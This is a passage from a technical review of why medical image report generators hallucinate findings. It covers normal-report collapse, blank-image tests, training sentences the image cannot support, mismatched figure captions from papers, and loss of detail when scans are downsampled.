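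The table compares the results. ROUGE-L measures how much wording a report shares with the reference report. Clinical F1 combines precision and recall over 18 findings, where recall is the share of true findings that the model reported. "Rare" and "common" refer to the least and most frequent quarters of those findings. The effective number of word pairs measures how varied the wording is. It equals 2^H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of all the two-word sequences in the reports. It falls when a few phrases make up most of the text.

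| Source of reports | ROUGE-L | Clinical F1 | Effective word pairs | Recall, rare | Recall, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | – | – | 2,402 | – | – |
| CT-CHAT | 0.382 | 0.189 | 392 | 3.5% | 20.7% |
| HULU-Med | 0.340 | 0.194 | 1,393 | 5.8% | 30.0% |
| Reg2RG | 0.245 | 0.185 | 528 | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| SAMF | 0.388 | 0.097 | 271 | 0.0% | 18.7% |
| CLarGen | 0.298 | 0.486 | 1,826 | 62.8% | 62.2% |

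SAMF had the highest word overlap and the lowest clinical F1, since a stock normal report shares many phrases with almost any reference. On a subset of 1,564 scans, CT-CHAT wrote the same report of a normal chest 452 times (28.9%). SAMF's most common report, also normal, appeared 325 times, while the most common report by radiologists appeared 13 times.

On the same subset, HULU-Med missed most of the rare findings even though 99.2% of its reports were unique. The four models also missed at least 70% of the common findings. We would expect this from the Bayes example if even the common findings appear in fewer than half of the reports, because "absent" is then more likely to be correct than "present" for every finding.

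One possible explanation is that the models did not receive good enough image features. To test this, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues took HLIP, the strongest of the three CT encoders they had compared, and fed its features as visual tokens into two general vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision. They trained both to write reports. The Qwen version still produced the same report for 25.2% of the scans, and the Llama version for 17.6%. The two models reported an average of 1.51 and 1.97 findings per scan, respectively, while the true average was 3.43.

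The missing findings were often detectable in the encoder's features. The Qwen version left out 69.3% of the findings that a classifier using the same encoder correctly detected, and the Llama version left out 59.6%. Giving the models the image therefore did not prevent collapse. The experiment had no run without the image, so it does not measure how much the two models used it, but about half of the findings they reported were correct.

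The comparison with the classifier reflects its training as well as its access to evidence. Training weighted each finding inversely to its frequency, which removes much of the advantage of predicting "absent" for rare findings. As a result, the classifier reported 6.06 findings per scan, compared with the true 3.43. CLarGen passes the classifier's results to a language model that writes the report, so it also tends to report too many findings.

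In the published averages, a scan has 3.43 findings. CLarGen reported about 2.3 of them, missed 1.2 and added 3.0 false ones, for a total of 4.2 errors. The Qwen and Llama versions made about 3.3 and 3.2 errors, and a report that called every scan normal would make 3.4. CLarGen is much better at finding disease, but by this simple count it makes the most errors, and most of them are hallucinated findings. Whether it is the better system depends on how much worse it is to miss a finding than to invent one.

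In a larger comparison, *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to count clinically significant errors in reports from 13 CT and 10 chest X-ray models. Several chest X-ray models made fewer errors than a fixed normal report used for every patient, but most CT models made more. Each correct finding removes one of the fixed report's omissions and each unsupported finding adds an error, so a model does worse than the fixed report when it reports more unsupported findings than correct ones, as most CT models did.

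### Changing the training text

If the large number of normal sentences causes collapse, removing them should help. Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues (2026) tried this on CT-RATE in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation*. They estimated that normal text made up 90% of the training signal in the original reports. Their earlier models, trained on those reports, collapsed within one to four passes through the data. When they trained on the positive findings alone, the model went more than 15 passes without collapsing.

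The encoder was frozen (its weights did not change during this training), so a better encoder cannot explain the recovery. This makes the experiment stronger evidence for the role of report text than a correlation between frequency and error would be. However, the full system's final clinical F1 of 0.429 also reflects several other changes. By the logic of Bayes' rule, training only on positive findings should also make a model more likely to report disease that is not there.

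Bumgardner and colleagues then measured how much the finished model depended on the scan, and attributed 56.6% of its report quality to visual tokens from the patient's own scan. The rest apparently came from what the model could write about any chest CT.

### Reports written from blank images

Replacing the scan with a blank image shows more directly what a report generator tends to write without information from the scan. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, ran this test on their model, CheXLoc, and on other chest X-ray systems. They scored the reports with 1/RadCliQ-V1, an automatic measure that is higher when a report is likely to contain fewer errors.

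CheXLoc scored 1.226 on 2,347 images and about 0.79, or 65% as much, when the images were blank (calculated from the reported drop of 0.434). MAIRA-2, a larger model in the main comparison, scored less than that even with the real radiographs, at 0.694. CheXLoc can also read the reason for the scan and the patient's history, so some of its blank-image score may come from those. Liu and colleagues take a large drop as a sign that a model uses the image. CheXLoc had the largest drop in the main comparison, and the other systems there lost between 0.019 and 0.235.

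Liu and colleagues also compared example reports from ten systems. Given a blank image, five of them (CheXLoc, MAIRA-2, MedGemma, CheXagent and RADDINO) wrote reports without abnormal findings, and the other five (MedVersa, BiomedCLIP, AFLoc, CheXWorld and EGMA) reported abnormalities. Liu and colleagues consider a normal report a reasonable response to a blank image, although they would prefer a model to flag the image as invalid.

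The split is harder to explain by report text alone. RADDINO, BiomedCLIP, AFLoc, CheXWorld and EGMA are image encoders that cannot write reports, so Liu and colleagues attached the same small language model, DistilGPT-2, to each and trained the pairs to write them. Only the RADDINO version wrote a normal report. The encoder still turns a blank image into features, which are unlike any in the language model's training, and different encoders can change the text in different ways. A blank-image test therefore measures the combined effect of the prior and the system's response to an unusual input.

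*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) gives similarly mixed results for seven report generators. For each, the researchers counted the kinds of abnormality it reported as present or possible, first on 500 real radiographs and then on an all-black image.

| Report generator | Average on real radiographs | All-black image |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| RGRG | 1.5 | 0 |
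| RadCarve | 1.6 | 0 |
| PriorRG | 2.2 | 1 |
| ChEX | 2.9 | 1 |
| CURE | 4.3 | 3 |
| R2Gen-Mamba | 0.6 | 1 |

Six of the seven systems reported fewer abnormalities than usual, but only three reported none. ChEX reported a mildly enlarged heart, and CURE described a new opacity in the left lower lobe that might be pneumonia. RadCarve wrote that the heart and lungs had changed little since an earlier study, which counts as zero abnormalities, but a black image gives no evidence for that claim either. The right-hand column is based on one black image and one report per system, so the differences between systems may not be reliable.

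### Why some models default to normal and others to disease

These results seem to conflict with those for general chat models. When the evidence is weak, report generators tend to describe normal findings, though with many exceptions, while chat models often name a disease. Gemini 3 Pro did this when Asadi and colleagues asked it for diagnoses without providing the scans.

A normal report can be the most likely single report even when most scans are abnormal, which resolves part of the conflict. The CT-RATE scans had an average of 3.43 of the 18 findings, so each finding was present in about 19% of scans on average. If the findings were independent and equally common, only about 2% of scans would have none of them. A normal report would still be the most likely one, because each finding is more likely to be absent than present. A model that always chose the most likely option would call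 every scan normal, while one that sampled from the same probabilities would mention some abnormality about 98% of the time. Real findings occur together, so the true percentages differ, but the same effect remains.

In the answers that Asadi and colleagues sampled, "normal" was common, but the diseases together outnumbered it. The same probabilities can therefore look biased towards health or disease, depending on whether researchers take the most likely answer or add up all the diseases.

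Wang and Li set the models to choose the most likely words, so sampling does not explain their results, but their requests may help explain them. In one request, they asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could account for the image. In another, they asked for all visible findings, with their locations and severity, which presupposes that there is something to find. Across the five models that write free text, hallucination rates were 96.5% to 98.8% for the differential diagnosis but 20.8% to 65.0% for the yes-or-no questions. Answers were also longer for the differential diagnosis, averaging 1,876 characters compared with 299 for the yes-or-no questions, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes.

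Training data is another likely cause. Report generators learn from routine hospital reports, while chat models also learn from websites and textbooks, which tend to show noteworthy images. Wang and Li suggest that the training collections contain too many abnormal reports, but they did not test this. Their suggestion is compatible with Bumgardner and colleagues' estimate that 90% of the training signal is normal text, because a report with one abnormality can consist mostly of normal sentences. In Quigley and colleagues' training set, for example, the labelling software marked only 33.4% of reports as having no finding.

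The two groups of models also overlap. Qwen2-VL usually answered "no" when Wang and Li asked about a finding, and MedGemma, which can answer questions as well as draft reports, wrote a normal report for Liu and colleagues' blank image. None of these experiments tested chat models and report generators on the same blank image with the same request. Nor did any compare what versions of the same model, trained on collections with different shares of normal reports, wrote for a blank image. That comparison would separate the effect of the training text from that of the prompt.

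## What do models learn from reports that describe more than the image shows?

Phrases like "unchanged from the prior study" are only one kind of wording that models learn from reports but cannot support from the image. Besides earlier scans, a radiologist usually has other views, the reason for the request and notes on recent treatment. Many report generators train on only one image per report, so some of their target sentences are not image-inferable, meaning no reader could derive them from that image.

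### Learning how often to compare

Suppose that some training images look alike to the model, and that a share q of their reports compare the film with an earlier one. The model gives such a comparison a probability p. Its average training error on that choice is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The training error is lowest when p, the probability the model gives to a comparison with an earlier film, equals q, the share of reports that contain one. If half the reports contain a comparison, the model does best by giving it a probability of 50%. A model that has no earlier film would be right to set p to zero, but that makes the error infinite.

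A model that samples from these probabilities invents comparisons about as often as radiologists make real ones, but one that always picks the most likely wording can invent them either more or less often.

The image can affect q without giving evidence for the comparison. A film that shows a chest drain and surgical wires probably belongs to an inpatient with several earlier films, so a model may write "unchanged" more often when it detects them. Swapping the image would then change the output, even though the model had no earlier film to compare with either image.

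The table goes through an invented report on one frontal chest radiograph.

| Sentence | Image-inferable? | What the radiologist relied on |
|---|---|---|
| "Small right pleural effusion." | Yes | The film |
| "It has shrunk since yesterday." | No | Yesterday's film |
| "The lateral view shows a collapsed vertebra." | No | A second image |
| "Bypass surgery last week." | No (wires show an operation, but not its date) | The clinical history |
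| "The chest drain came out this morning." | No | Notes on the procedure |
| "No pneumothorax." | Yes | The film, and the reason for the request |
| "I telephoned these results to the ward." | No | The call |
| "Suggest CT if the fever persists." | No | The fever, and medical judgement |

Next-word training treats all eight sentences alike. The pneumothorax sentence is a mixed case, because the film can show that there is no pneumothorax but not why the radiologist mentioned it. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much that choice depends on the indication, the stated reason for the scan. Among MIMIC-CXR reports that did not diagnose a pneumothorax, radiologists explicitly ruled one out in 42.7% of those whose indication mentioned it and 9.1% of the rest. For fractures, the figures were 14.0% and 0.3%.

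### How much report content goes beyond the image

Comparisons with earlier scans are the best-measured kind of report content that the image doesn't show. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) found at least one of 18 keywords, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", in 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports. That figure is somewhat too high, because the most common keyword, "change", also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine". Nguyen and colleagues found comparisons in 52.6% of the training reports. Their figure is probably lower because they worked with the impression, the short summary at the end of a report.

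They also counted recommendations (10.5% of reports) and previous procedures (1.2%), but these figures are rough. The search for recommendations included "suggest", which also occurs in "findings suggest pneumonia". The search for procedures used only "status", as in "status post" (meaning "after"), so it would miss most other descriptions of an operation.

An ultrasound operator watches a moving image but archives only a few stills. In *Beyond Report Imitation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a radiologist to compare individual statements from breast, thyroid and liver reports with the archived images alone, and the radiologist judged 25.2% of the statements unsupported. Only one person did the rating, but the count was not limited to statements containing a telltale word.

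Mammography reports often include results from other scans. *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026) describes a training set that excludes ultrasound and MRI findings. The researchers also excluded BI-RADS 6, a category for cancers already confirmed by a tissue sample. However, they kept lesions that radiologists had described from three-dimensional mammograms, hoping the model would learn to detect faint traces of them in the two-dimensional images. Where no trace is visible, the model learns from that text to report lesions that the image does not show.

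### Deleting comparisons from the training text

Quigley and colleagues tested whether the training text causes invented comparisons. RadTex referred to earlier reports in 43.0% of the reports it generated, although it never receives an earlier report or film. They then deleted the training sentences that contained "prior" or "compar" and retrained the model. The invented references fell by 99.8%, to about one in 1,000 reports.

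This is the most direct causal evidence for any proposed cause of hallucination, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the error almost disappeared, while the model still received the same kind of image. They also didn't need a radiologist to decide which references to earlier studies were false, because a model that isn't given an earlier study has no information about what that study showed.

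The 99.8% applies only to wording that the search could detect, because the researchers used the same search to clean the training text and to count the errors. A sample report from the final RadTex model, which was trained on cleaned text, still implies an earlier image by describing the central chest as "stable in appearance" and mentioning a "residual" effusion.

Deleting whole sentences also lowered RadTex's clinical F1 by 4.0%, probably because a sentence like "Compared with the prior film, the effusion is larger" reports a current effusion as well as a change. The image features did not get worse. In a separate comparison, a classifier that used them to detect nine conditions had an AUC of 79.3% after training on the cleaned reports and 78.7% after training on the originals.

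The experiment explains why models make statements that no single image could support, but not why they report an opacity that isn't there. A radiograph can show an opacity, so this error may occur because the encoder lost the relevant detail or because the language prior outweighed that detail. Deleting comparisons from the training text would not fix either problem.

### Rewriting reports instead of deleting sentences

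Rewriting can preserve the current finding, as when "New large right pneumothorax" becomes "Large right pneumothorax" or "resolved opacities" becomes "no opacities". Some sentences are harder to repair. Ramesh and colleagues point out that an editor has to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart, but the editor can't tell from the sentence whether the heart is normal or enlarged. Their automatic method, which deleted individual words, sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

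Nguyen and colleagues had a language model apply seven rules for removing or rewriting comparisons, procedures, recommendations, communication notes and mentions of the view. They discarded any edit that changed a finding's label. After this cleaning, 30.5% of the training reports still contained a word that suggested a comparison.

Their report generator has an unusual design that makes the source of its errors easier to trace. An image classifier lists the conditions it detects, and a language model, LLaMA-7B, turns the list into a report without receiving the image or its features. If LLaMA-7B mentions an earlier scan, the mention must come from its training text or its prompt. The table compares three versions.

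| Training reports | Indication in the prompt | Reports with any unsupported content | Reports that mention an earlier scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 32.2% | 23.5% |
| Cleaned | Yes | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| Cleaned | No | 12.8% | 7.2% |

Cleaning reduced unsupported content by almost half when the prompt included the indication. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the counts for the separate kinds of content add up to less than the totals. Accuracy on positive findings barely changed (F1 was 0.319 before cleaning and 0.318 after), as expected when the findings come from a separate classifier.

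The model mentioned earlier scans more often when the indication was added because it copied or elaborated on the prompt. When an indication mentioned a catheter "pulled yesterday", the model reported that a tube had been removed since the last film, which the prompt at least partly supported. When another indication was to check for a new effusion after drainage, the model wrote that the effusion had "decreased in size", which neither the prompt nor the list of conditions supported. The keyword count includes both statements as hallucinations.

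### Supplying the missing context

Researchers can also leave the reports as they are and give the model more of what the radiologist had. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* describes two versions of MedGemma-4B trained on the same kind of structured report. One received a single image, while the other also received further views, the indication, the imaging technique and earlier studies, where available. The researchers then tested both without the extra context and searched the output for 33 words and phrases that imply change over time.

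| Section of the report | Trained on one image | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The second model invented fewer comparisons even though its target reports still contained them. The extra input lets the model learn a high q in the earlier formula for patients with an earlier study in the prompt and a lower q for patients without one. The lower q need not be zero, because a radiologist may have had an earlier film that the dataset lacks. The word list also includes "new" and "developing", which do not always refer to an earlier scan.

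Training with context did not make the model much better at recognising disease from one image. On the main test set, without context, its clinical F1 was 40.6% for findings and 51.6% for impressions, compared with 40.2% and 52.7% for the model trained on single images. When the researchers supplied the context during testing too, its scores rose to 43.4% and 57.1%. The experiment changed several inputs at once, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in invented comparisons came from the earlier studies.

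*CCD* (2025) reports that adding the original report's comparison section, which refers to earlier scans, to the prompt consistently lowered the quality of generated reports when the model had only the current frontal film. Adding the indication improved detection of an enlarged heart, but clinical scores generally declined whichever section the researchers added.

In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on reports cleaned of comparisons cannot describe real changes when a hospital does provide the earlier film. Training with context avoids this problem. The researchers' own method changes neither the training text nor the model's weights. They record how the model's internal features differ between paired reports, one that refers to the past and one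 that doesn't. From these differences they calculate a direction that should represent historical wording but not the findings, and they use it to adjust the features at each step as the model writes.

They tried this on BiomedGPT, a general biomedical model. A classifier's score for historical wording fell by about 20%, from 0.237 to 0.189, and clinical F1 rose from 0.224 to 0.321. RadTex's reduction was far larger, although the measures differ. Users could switch the adjustment off when an earlier film is available. LLaVA-Med, another medical model, was harder to steer this way.

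### Findings from images the model did not receive

A report can describe a finding that its paired image doesn't support without mentioning another scan. In Zou and colleagues' example, the radiologist saw small effusions on the lateral radiograph. If the report said only "small bilateral effusions", a search for words like "prior" or "lateral" would not flag it. A model trained on that sentence and only the frontal film would learn to report effusions from an image that might not show any. Unsupported text could therefore also teach a model to invent ordinary findings.

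The ultrasound study comes closer to testing this because its filter checks each statement against the archived images. Yang and colleagues used language models for these checks, and the models' decisions matched the radiologist's in 78.9% of cases. A model trained on the original reports scored 61.28 out of 100 on a measure that penalises omissions, wrong statements and unsupported additions. Training on the filtered reports raised the score to 63.01.

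The gain is small, and the comparison favours the second model because the scoring standard came from the same filtering process as its training text. Further training on questions about which image supports which finding raised the score to 71.44. On this measure, teaching the model to connect statements with images helped more than removing unsupported statements.

### What radiologists leave out

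Reports also omit things that the image does show. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compares the reports of 1,000 studies with separate annotations of the images. In 239 cases, the report counted as normal but the annotator had marked an abnormality. In another 194, the report counted as abnormal but the annotator had found none.

Mistakes were rare among the cases that two radiologists reviewed. More often, the annotator and the reporting radiologist had different aims or different thresholds for what to report. A radiologist might mention a borderline enlarged heart as a precaution, while the annotator ignored it. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) gives an example of the opposite, in which the heart was enlarged on the image but the radiologist did not mention it in the findings. Researchers usually label such unmentioned findings "absent".

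Suppose that radiologists mention an old, healed rib fracture on only 30% of the films that show one. Even a model that recognised every such fracture would learn to assign a probability of about 30% to mentioning it, and would never report one if it always chose the more likely option. The omission would look like poor vision, although the model had detected the fracture and learned the radiologists' habit of leaving it out. Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues (2025) argue in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* that this selectivity limits how fully a model trained on reports can describe an image. It also affects scoring, since a model that mentions the fracture can appear to have invented it when the reference report omits it.

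In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to detect named findings in CT scans. If a radiologist explicitly rules out a finding, it counts as a negative example with a weight of 1. If the report doesn't mention the finding, they treat that as weaker evidence that it is absent and use a weight of 0.3, or zero if the report contains a close synonym. Uncertain findings also have a weight of zero.

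Test results also depend on which findings are counted as absent. On a set of abdominal CT scans, the model had an AUC of 92.3% when the test included only findings that radiologists had confirmed or ruled out. When unmentioned findings also counted as absent, the AUC fell to 88.9%. The model may have detected some findings that the radiologists left out, but findings that radiologists explicitly rule out may also be easier to judge.

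## Do figures and captions from medical papers teach false descriptions?

Medical papers are another large source of training images paired with text. PubMed Central, a free archive, contains more than 10 million biomedical articles, and developers can take figures and captions from the open-access ones without needing hospital records. *Open-PMC-18M* (Baghbanzadeh, Ashkezari et al., 2025) traces the growth of collections of such figures from about 80,000 radiology images in ROCO (2018) to 24 million image-caption pairs in BIOMEDICA (2025).

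Authors write captions for readers who can see the whole figure and the article. If a developer pairs a caption with a single image from the figure, some of the caption's statements can be false for that image.

### Why captions fit their images badly

Many figures combine several images, or panels, under one caption. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues ran panel-detection software on 6 million biomedical figures and found about 32 million panels, more than five per figure. Many panels are not medical images. *MedPMC* (2026) split figures into 12.5 million panels with matching text, then discarded 5.2 million of them as charts, diagrams and other non-medical content.

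Captions also tend to give the authors' conclusions, which may have come from a biopsy or a blood test, with little description of the image's appearance. A caption such as "CT scan of a patient with tuberculosis" doesn't identify which shadows on the scan matter.

Images in medical papers often have arrows, letters and other marks on them. In *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models*, Hallitschke, Eickhoff and Berens (2026) built PubMed-Ophtha, a collection of 102,023 panels from papers on eye imaging. Their software detected marks on 27% of the panels. A model could learn to associate the word "lesion" with an arrow, which a scan straight from the hospital would not have. The marks can also be useful, because they show which part of the image a phrase refers to. *From Panel to Pixel* (2025) describes a training set for which software used such marks to create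 619,424 links between phrases and image regions.

Published cases are also unusual, because authors have little reason to publish a normal scan. Some collections add to this bias. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PhenoLIP*, searched PubMed Central for captions that named an abnormality from a standard list, so nearly every caption they collected mentions one.

The images have usually lost detail too. Hallitschke and colleagues took their figures from the PDFs of articles because the separate image files in PubMed Central are often compressed and have a lower resolution. Even in the PDF, a CT figure shows only the intensity window that the article's authors chose.

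### One caption attached to one panel

Suppose that a paper on lung cancer has a figure with four panels and this invented caption:

"A 54-year-old man with lung cancer. (A) The first radiograph shows a large right pleural effusion. (B) CT shows a 3 cm mass in the right upper lobe (arrow). (C) Biopsy confirmed adenocarcinoma. (D) Three months after treatment, the effusion has resolved."

Panel D is a radiograph showing two clear lungs. The table shows what happens if a developer attaches the whole caption to that panel.

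| Phrase | Does it fit panel D? |
|---|---|
| "a large right pleural effusion" | False: the film shows no fluid |
| "CT shows" | False: the image is a radiograph |
| "a 3 cm mass in the right upper lobe" | False: the lungs are clear |
| "(arrow)" | False: the arrow is on panel B |
| "Biopsy confirmed adenocarcinoma" | True of the patient, but not image-inferable |
| "Three months after treatment, the effusion has resolved" | True, but the film shows only that there is no fluid now |

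Giving panel D only its own part of the caption would remove the false phrases, but not the comparison with an earlier film.

The harm from the false phrases depends on the kind of training. Next-word training teaches a model to predict every phrase in a caption, so the model learns how often captions of clear films mention an effusion shown in another panel, just as it learns how often hospital reports compare films.

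Developers often use figures and captions for contrastive training instead, which teaches an encoder to match images with their texts. (BiomedCLIP, a widely used medical encoder, learned from 15 million such pairs.) For image i in a batch of N pairs, the image-to-text half of the training error is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / (exp(sᵢ₁/τ) + … + exp(sᵢₙ/τ)) ]

Here sᵢₖ is the similarity between the features of image i and caption k, the sum covers all N captions in the batch, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the error. The error is low if the image matches its own caption better than it matches the others. The lung cancer caption could easily be the best match for panel D among 2,048 captions about skin, eyes and cells, even though most of its findings are wrong for that panel. False phrases therefore do less harm in contrastive training, but the training also moves the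 features of panels A and D towards the same text, although only one shows an effusion.

### Separating panels and splitting captions

To pair each panel with its text, software has to find the edges of the panels, split the caption and match each part to a panel. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues trained a panel detector on 500,000 artificial figures. They made these by arranging single images in grids, so they knew the exact position of every panel. The detector scored an F1 of 99.96% on new artificial figures but only 73.55% on real figures from a 2016 benchmark. An earlier detector, trained on about 2,000 hand-labelled figures, scored 64.85% on the same benchmark.

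Matching caption parts to panels usually relies on the letters printed on the panels. In *MEDICALNARRATIVES*, Ikezogwo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split each caption into lettered parts. They enlarged each panel fourfold, ran text-recognition software on it and accepted a letter only if its confidence score was at least 95%. The strict threshold keeps out other text, such as axis labels.

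Hallitschke and colleagues found that a language model split captions more reliably when it listed the panel letters before assigning text to each. With three worked examples in the prompt, the share of captions that could not be fully matched to human annotations fell from 18.4% to 10.6%. More examples reduced it to 6.4%. Where the letters were missing or unclear, a vision-language model matched the text to the panels.

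Liang and colleagues drew numbered boxes on each figure and had a vision-language model match each box to a piece of text. If the numbers of panels and text pieces differed, they kept the whole figure with its whole caption.

The table shows how well these steps worked when researchers checked them against human judgements.

| Step | Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding panels | Liang and colleagues | 200 figures | F1 of 93.4% |
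| Matching panels and text | Liang and colleagues | 300 pairs | 92.7% correct |
| Matching panels and text | Hallitschke and colleagues | 50 figures | 88% of panels correct, 6% wrong, 6% not assessable |

In Hallitschke and colleagues' check, the 6% that nobody could assess had boxes that covered more than one panel. All the wrong matches came from figures that needed the vision-language model. Those figures made up half of the sample, but the model matched only about a third of the panels in the full collection, so the collection's error rate is probably below 6%.

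If 7.3% of Liang and colleagues' 524,804 pairs were wrong, about 38,000 images would have the wrong text. These mistakes may be more harmful than random ones, because papers often show contrasting images side by side, such as a lung before and after treatment. Swapping the texts of panels A and D would teach the model the opposite of what each film shows.

### Does better pairing produce better models?

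Baghbanzadeh and colleagues trained one pair of image and text encoders on 6 million whole figures and another on 18 million separated panels. They tested both pairs on retrieval, which means finding the text that belongs to an image or the image that belongs to a text. The table shows how often the right match was among the top 200. It also shows F1 scores for classification without further training, in which the model chooses the label whose description best matches the image.

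| Test | Whole figures | Separated panels |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, chest radiograph to report | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| Retrieval, report to chest radiograph | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| Retrieval, average over three collections | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Classification, radiology | 30.3% | 36.7% |
| Classification, microscopy | 46.4% | 51.0% |
| Classification, visible-light images | 31.5% | 31.6% |

Separating the panels hardly changed average retrieval and made retrieval worse for chest radiographs. With stricter cut-offs of 10 or 50 matches, the average was slightly lower for separated panels. The gain in radiology classification came from two of the five tasks. Scores rose from 68.8% to 86.2% for detecting pneumonia on children's chest radiographs and from 26.9% to 50.4% for breast ultrasound. Scores fell on the other three tasks, which involved naming organs on CT. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues describe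 the gains in radiology as more limited than those for other kinds of image.

Each separated panel kept the entire caption of its figure, so the experiment does not test the effect of removing false phrases. Separation may even have made the text less accurate, since the caption in the lung cancer example is true of the complete figure but mostly false for panel D. The second training set was also three times larger and had gone through an extra filter for non-medical images, so the separation may not have caused the gains.

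Probes might show whether the image features themselves improved. Their average scores barely differed between the two encoders (80.24% and 80.23% for radiology), but nine of the 19 individual scores are identical to two decimal places. That would be surprising for two separately trained encoders, so the published figures may contain an error.

In one comparison, Liang and colleagues split the training figures into separate panels and rewrote the captions, but kept the model otherwise similar. The correct caption ranked in the top ten for 60.1% of images, up from 58.9%, and classification accuracy rose from 9.6% to 10.0%. Even these small gains may be partly due to the test, because its captions came from a similar process before clinical experts checked them.

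Despite these problems, text from papers can be more useful than clinical descriptions. Hallitschke and colleagues trained the same model on PubMed-Ophtha and, separately, on a collection of retinal images with clinical descriptions and keywords. In probes on 110 eye-related tasks, the average AUC was 88.6% after training on the papers and 85.7% after training on the clinical text. The advantage remained when they cut PubMed-Ophtha to about as many images as the clinical collection. However, they had already split the captions in the papers' data, and they did not train a version on whole captions.

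### Rewriting captions with other models

Splitting a caption cannot add details that it leaves out. If a caption names only a tumour, a model cannot learn from it about the normal organs nearby. Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ClinFusion*, give this "sparse supervision" as one reason for rewriting captions, along with the noise from multi-panel figures. They separated the panels, filtered the images and had two vision-language models produce detailed descriptions that had to agree. This gave them 610,000 new descriptions.

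Requiring two models to agree should remove errors that only one of them makes. It is less effective against shared language priors, because two models that have both learned to associate effusions with enlarged hearts may both describe an effusion that is not in the image.

Six radiologists ranked ClinFusion's reports above those of Gemini 3 Flash and HULU-Med, partly on how few invented findings the reports contained. This ranking doesn't show that the new captions helped, because they were less than 3% of ClinFusion's 22.2 million training samples and the system also had new encoders. The published ablations test the system's architecture but not the captions.

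Liang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their captions. The model received the original caption and a paragraph from the article, but not the image. They told it not to move findings from one panel to another and to leave out any finding it couldn't assign to a panel. They also asked it for details of the imaging method and view, which the original caption may not contain.

### Questions and answers written from captions

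Developers also use captions to create example conversations that teach a model to answer questions about images. For *LLaVA-Med* (2023), an early medical chat model, GPT-4 wrote these conversations from a figure's caption and sometimes related text from the article. The developers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it had no access to the image, but instructed it to present the information as being "in the image" and never to mention a caption.

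GPT-4 was therefore in much the same position as the models that Asadi and colleagues asked about missing images. From a caption that mentions only tuberculosis, it could describe the lung cavities that the disease often causes, whether or not the patient had any. A model trained on that answer would learn to state a textbook feature as an observation. To limit this, the prompt included instructions to avoid overconfidence and focus on visual aspects, but GPT-4 could not check its answers against the image.

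In *MedHallTune* (2025), GPT-4o writes a conversation with access to the image and its annotations, then compares it with the caption and related text without the image. The developers discard any conversation that contradicts the text. This check can catch details that GPT-4o invented, but not false statements from the caption. It could also remove a correct answer. If the whole lung cancer caption accompanied panel D, the statement "there is no effusion" would appear to contradict the caption.

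Human reviewers can find such errors by looking at the images. In *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) had medical reviewers assess samples from 234,956 training examples built from multi-panel figures. In a check of each step in the process, descriptions of individual panels scored lowest for correctness, averaging 4.3 out of 5.

Five reviewers also assessed 100 worked answers that select the relevant panels, reason about them and reach a conclusion. The answers averaged 3.35 out of 5 for choosing and interpreting the images and 3.96 for medical reasoning. A second review, which covered only answers with low initial scores, confirmed serious errors in the use of the images in nine of the 100 and may have missed others. These errors are in the training data, and the audit does not show how many of them the trained model repeated.

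### The link to hallucinated findings

None of these experiments measures whether better-matched captions reduce hallucinated findings. Most measure retrieval or classification, in which a model chooses among existing texts or labels instead of writing its own. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues leave report writing and question answering to future work. Chen and colleagues do test written answers, but they score how closely the answers match reference answers and do not compare training on correct captions with training on incorrect ones.

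The causal link is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because RadTex almost stopped referring to earlier reports after its developers deleted such references from its training data. But many models that train on figures from papers later also train on hospital reports or expert-written answers, which could weaken what they learned from bad captions.

To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same separated panels, one with whole captions and the other with correctly split captions, then count the false findings each reports on new images. If whole captions cause hallucinations, the copy trained on them should more often report an effusion on a clear film like panel D.

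## What is lost when a scan is shrunk to fit the model?

A model cannot describe a detail that was lost before the image reached the language model, even if trained on perfectly matched reports and captions. The input size limits how many pixels the encoder receives, the patch size determines how much of the body each feature vector summarises, and pooling determines how many visual tokens reach the language model.

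### From millimetres to visual tokens

*PatchCLIP enables region specific contrastive health record and image joint training* (Bhat, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,544 × 3,056 pixels as a typical size for a radiograph. If a chest radiograph of that size covers 350 mm of the patient from side to side, each pixel covers about 0.14 mm, and a 5 mm lung nodule (a small round spot that can be an early cancer) is about 36 pixels across. The table shows what remains at smaller image sizes, assuming an encoder with 14-pixel patches.

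| Input width | Width of one pixel | Size of a 5 mm nodule | Width of one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1.6 mm | 3 pixels | 22 mm |
| 336 pixels | 1.0 mm | 5 pixels | 15 mm |
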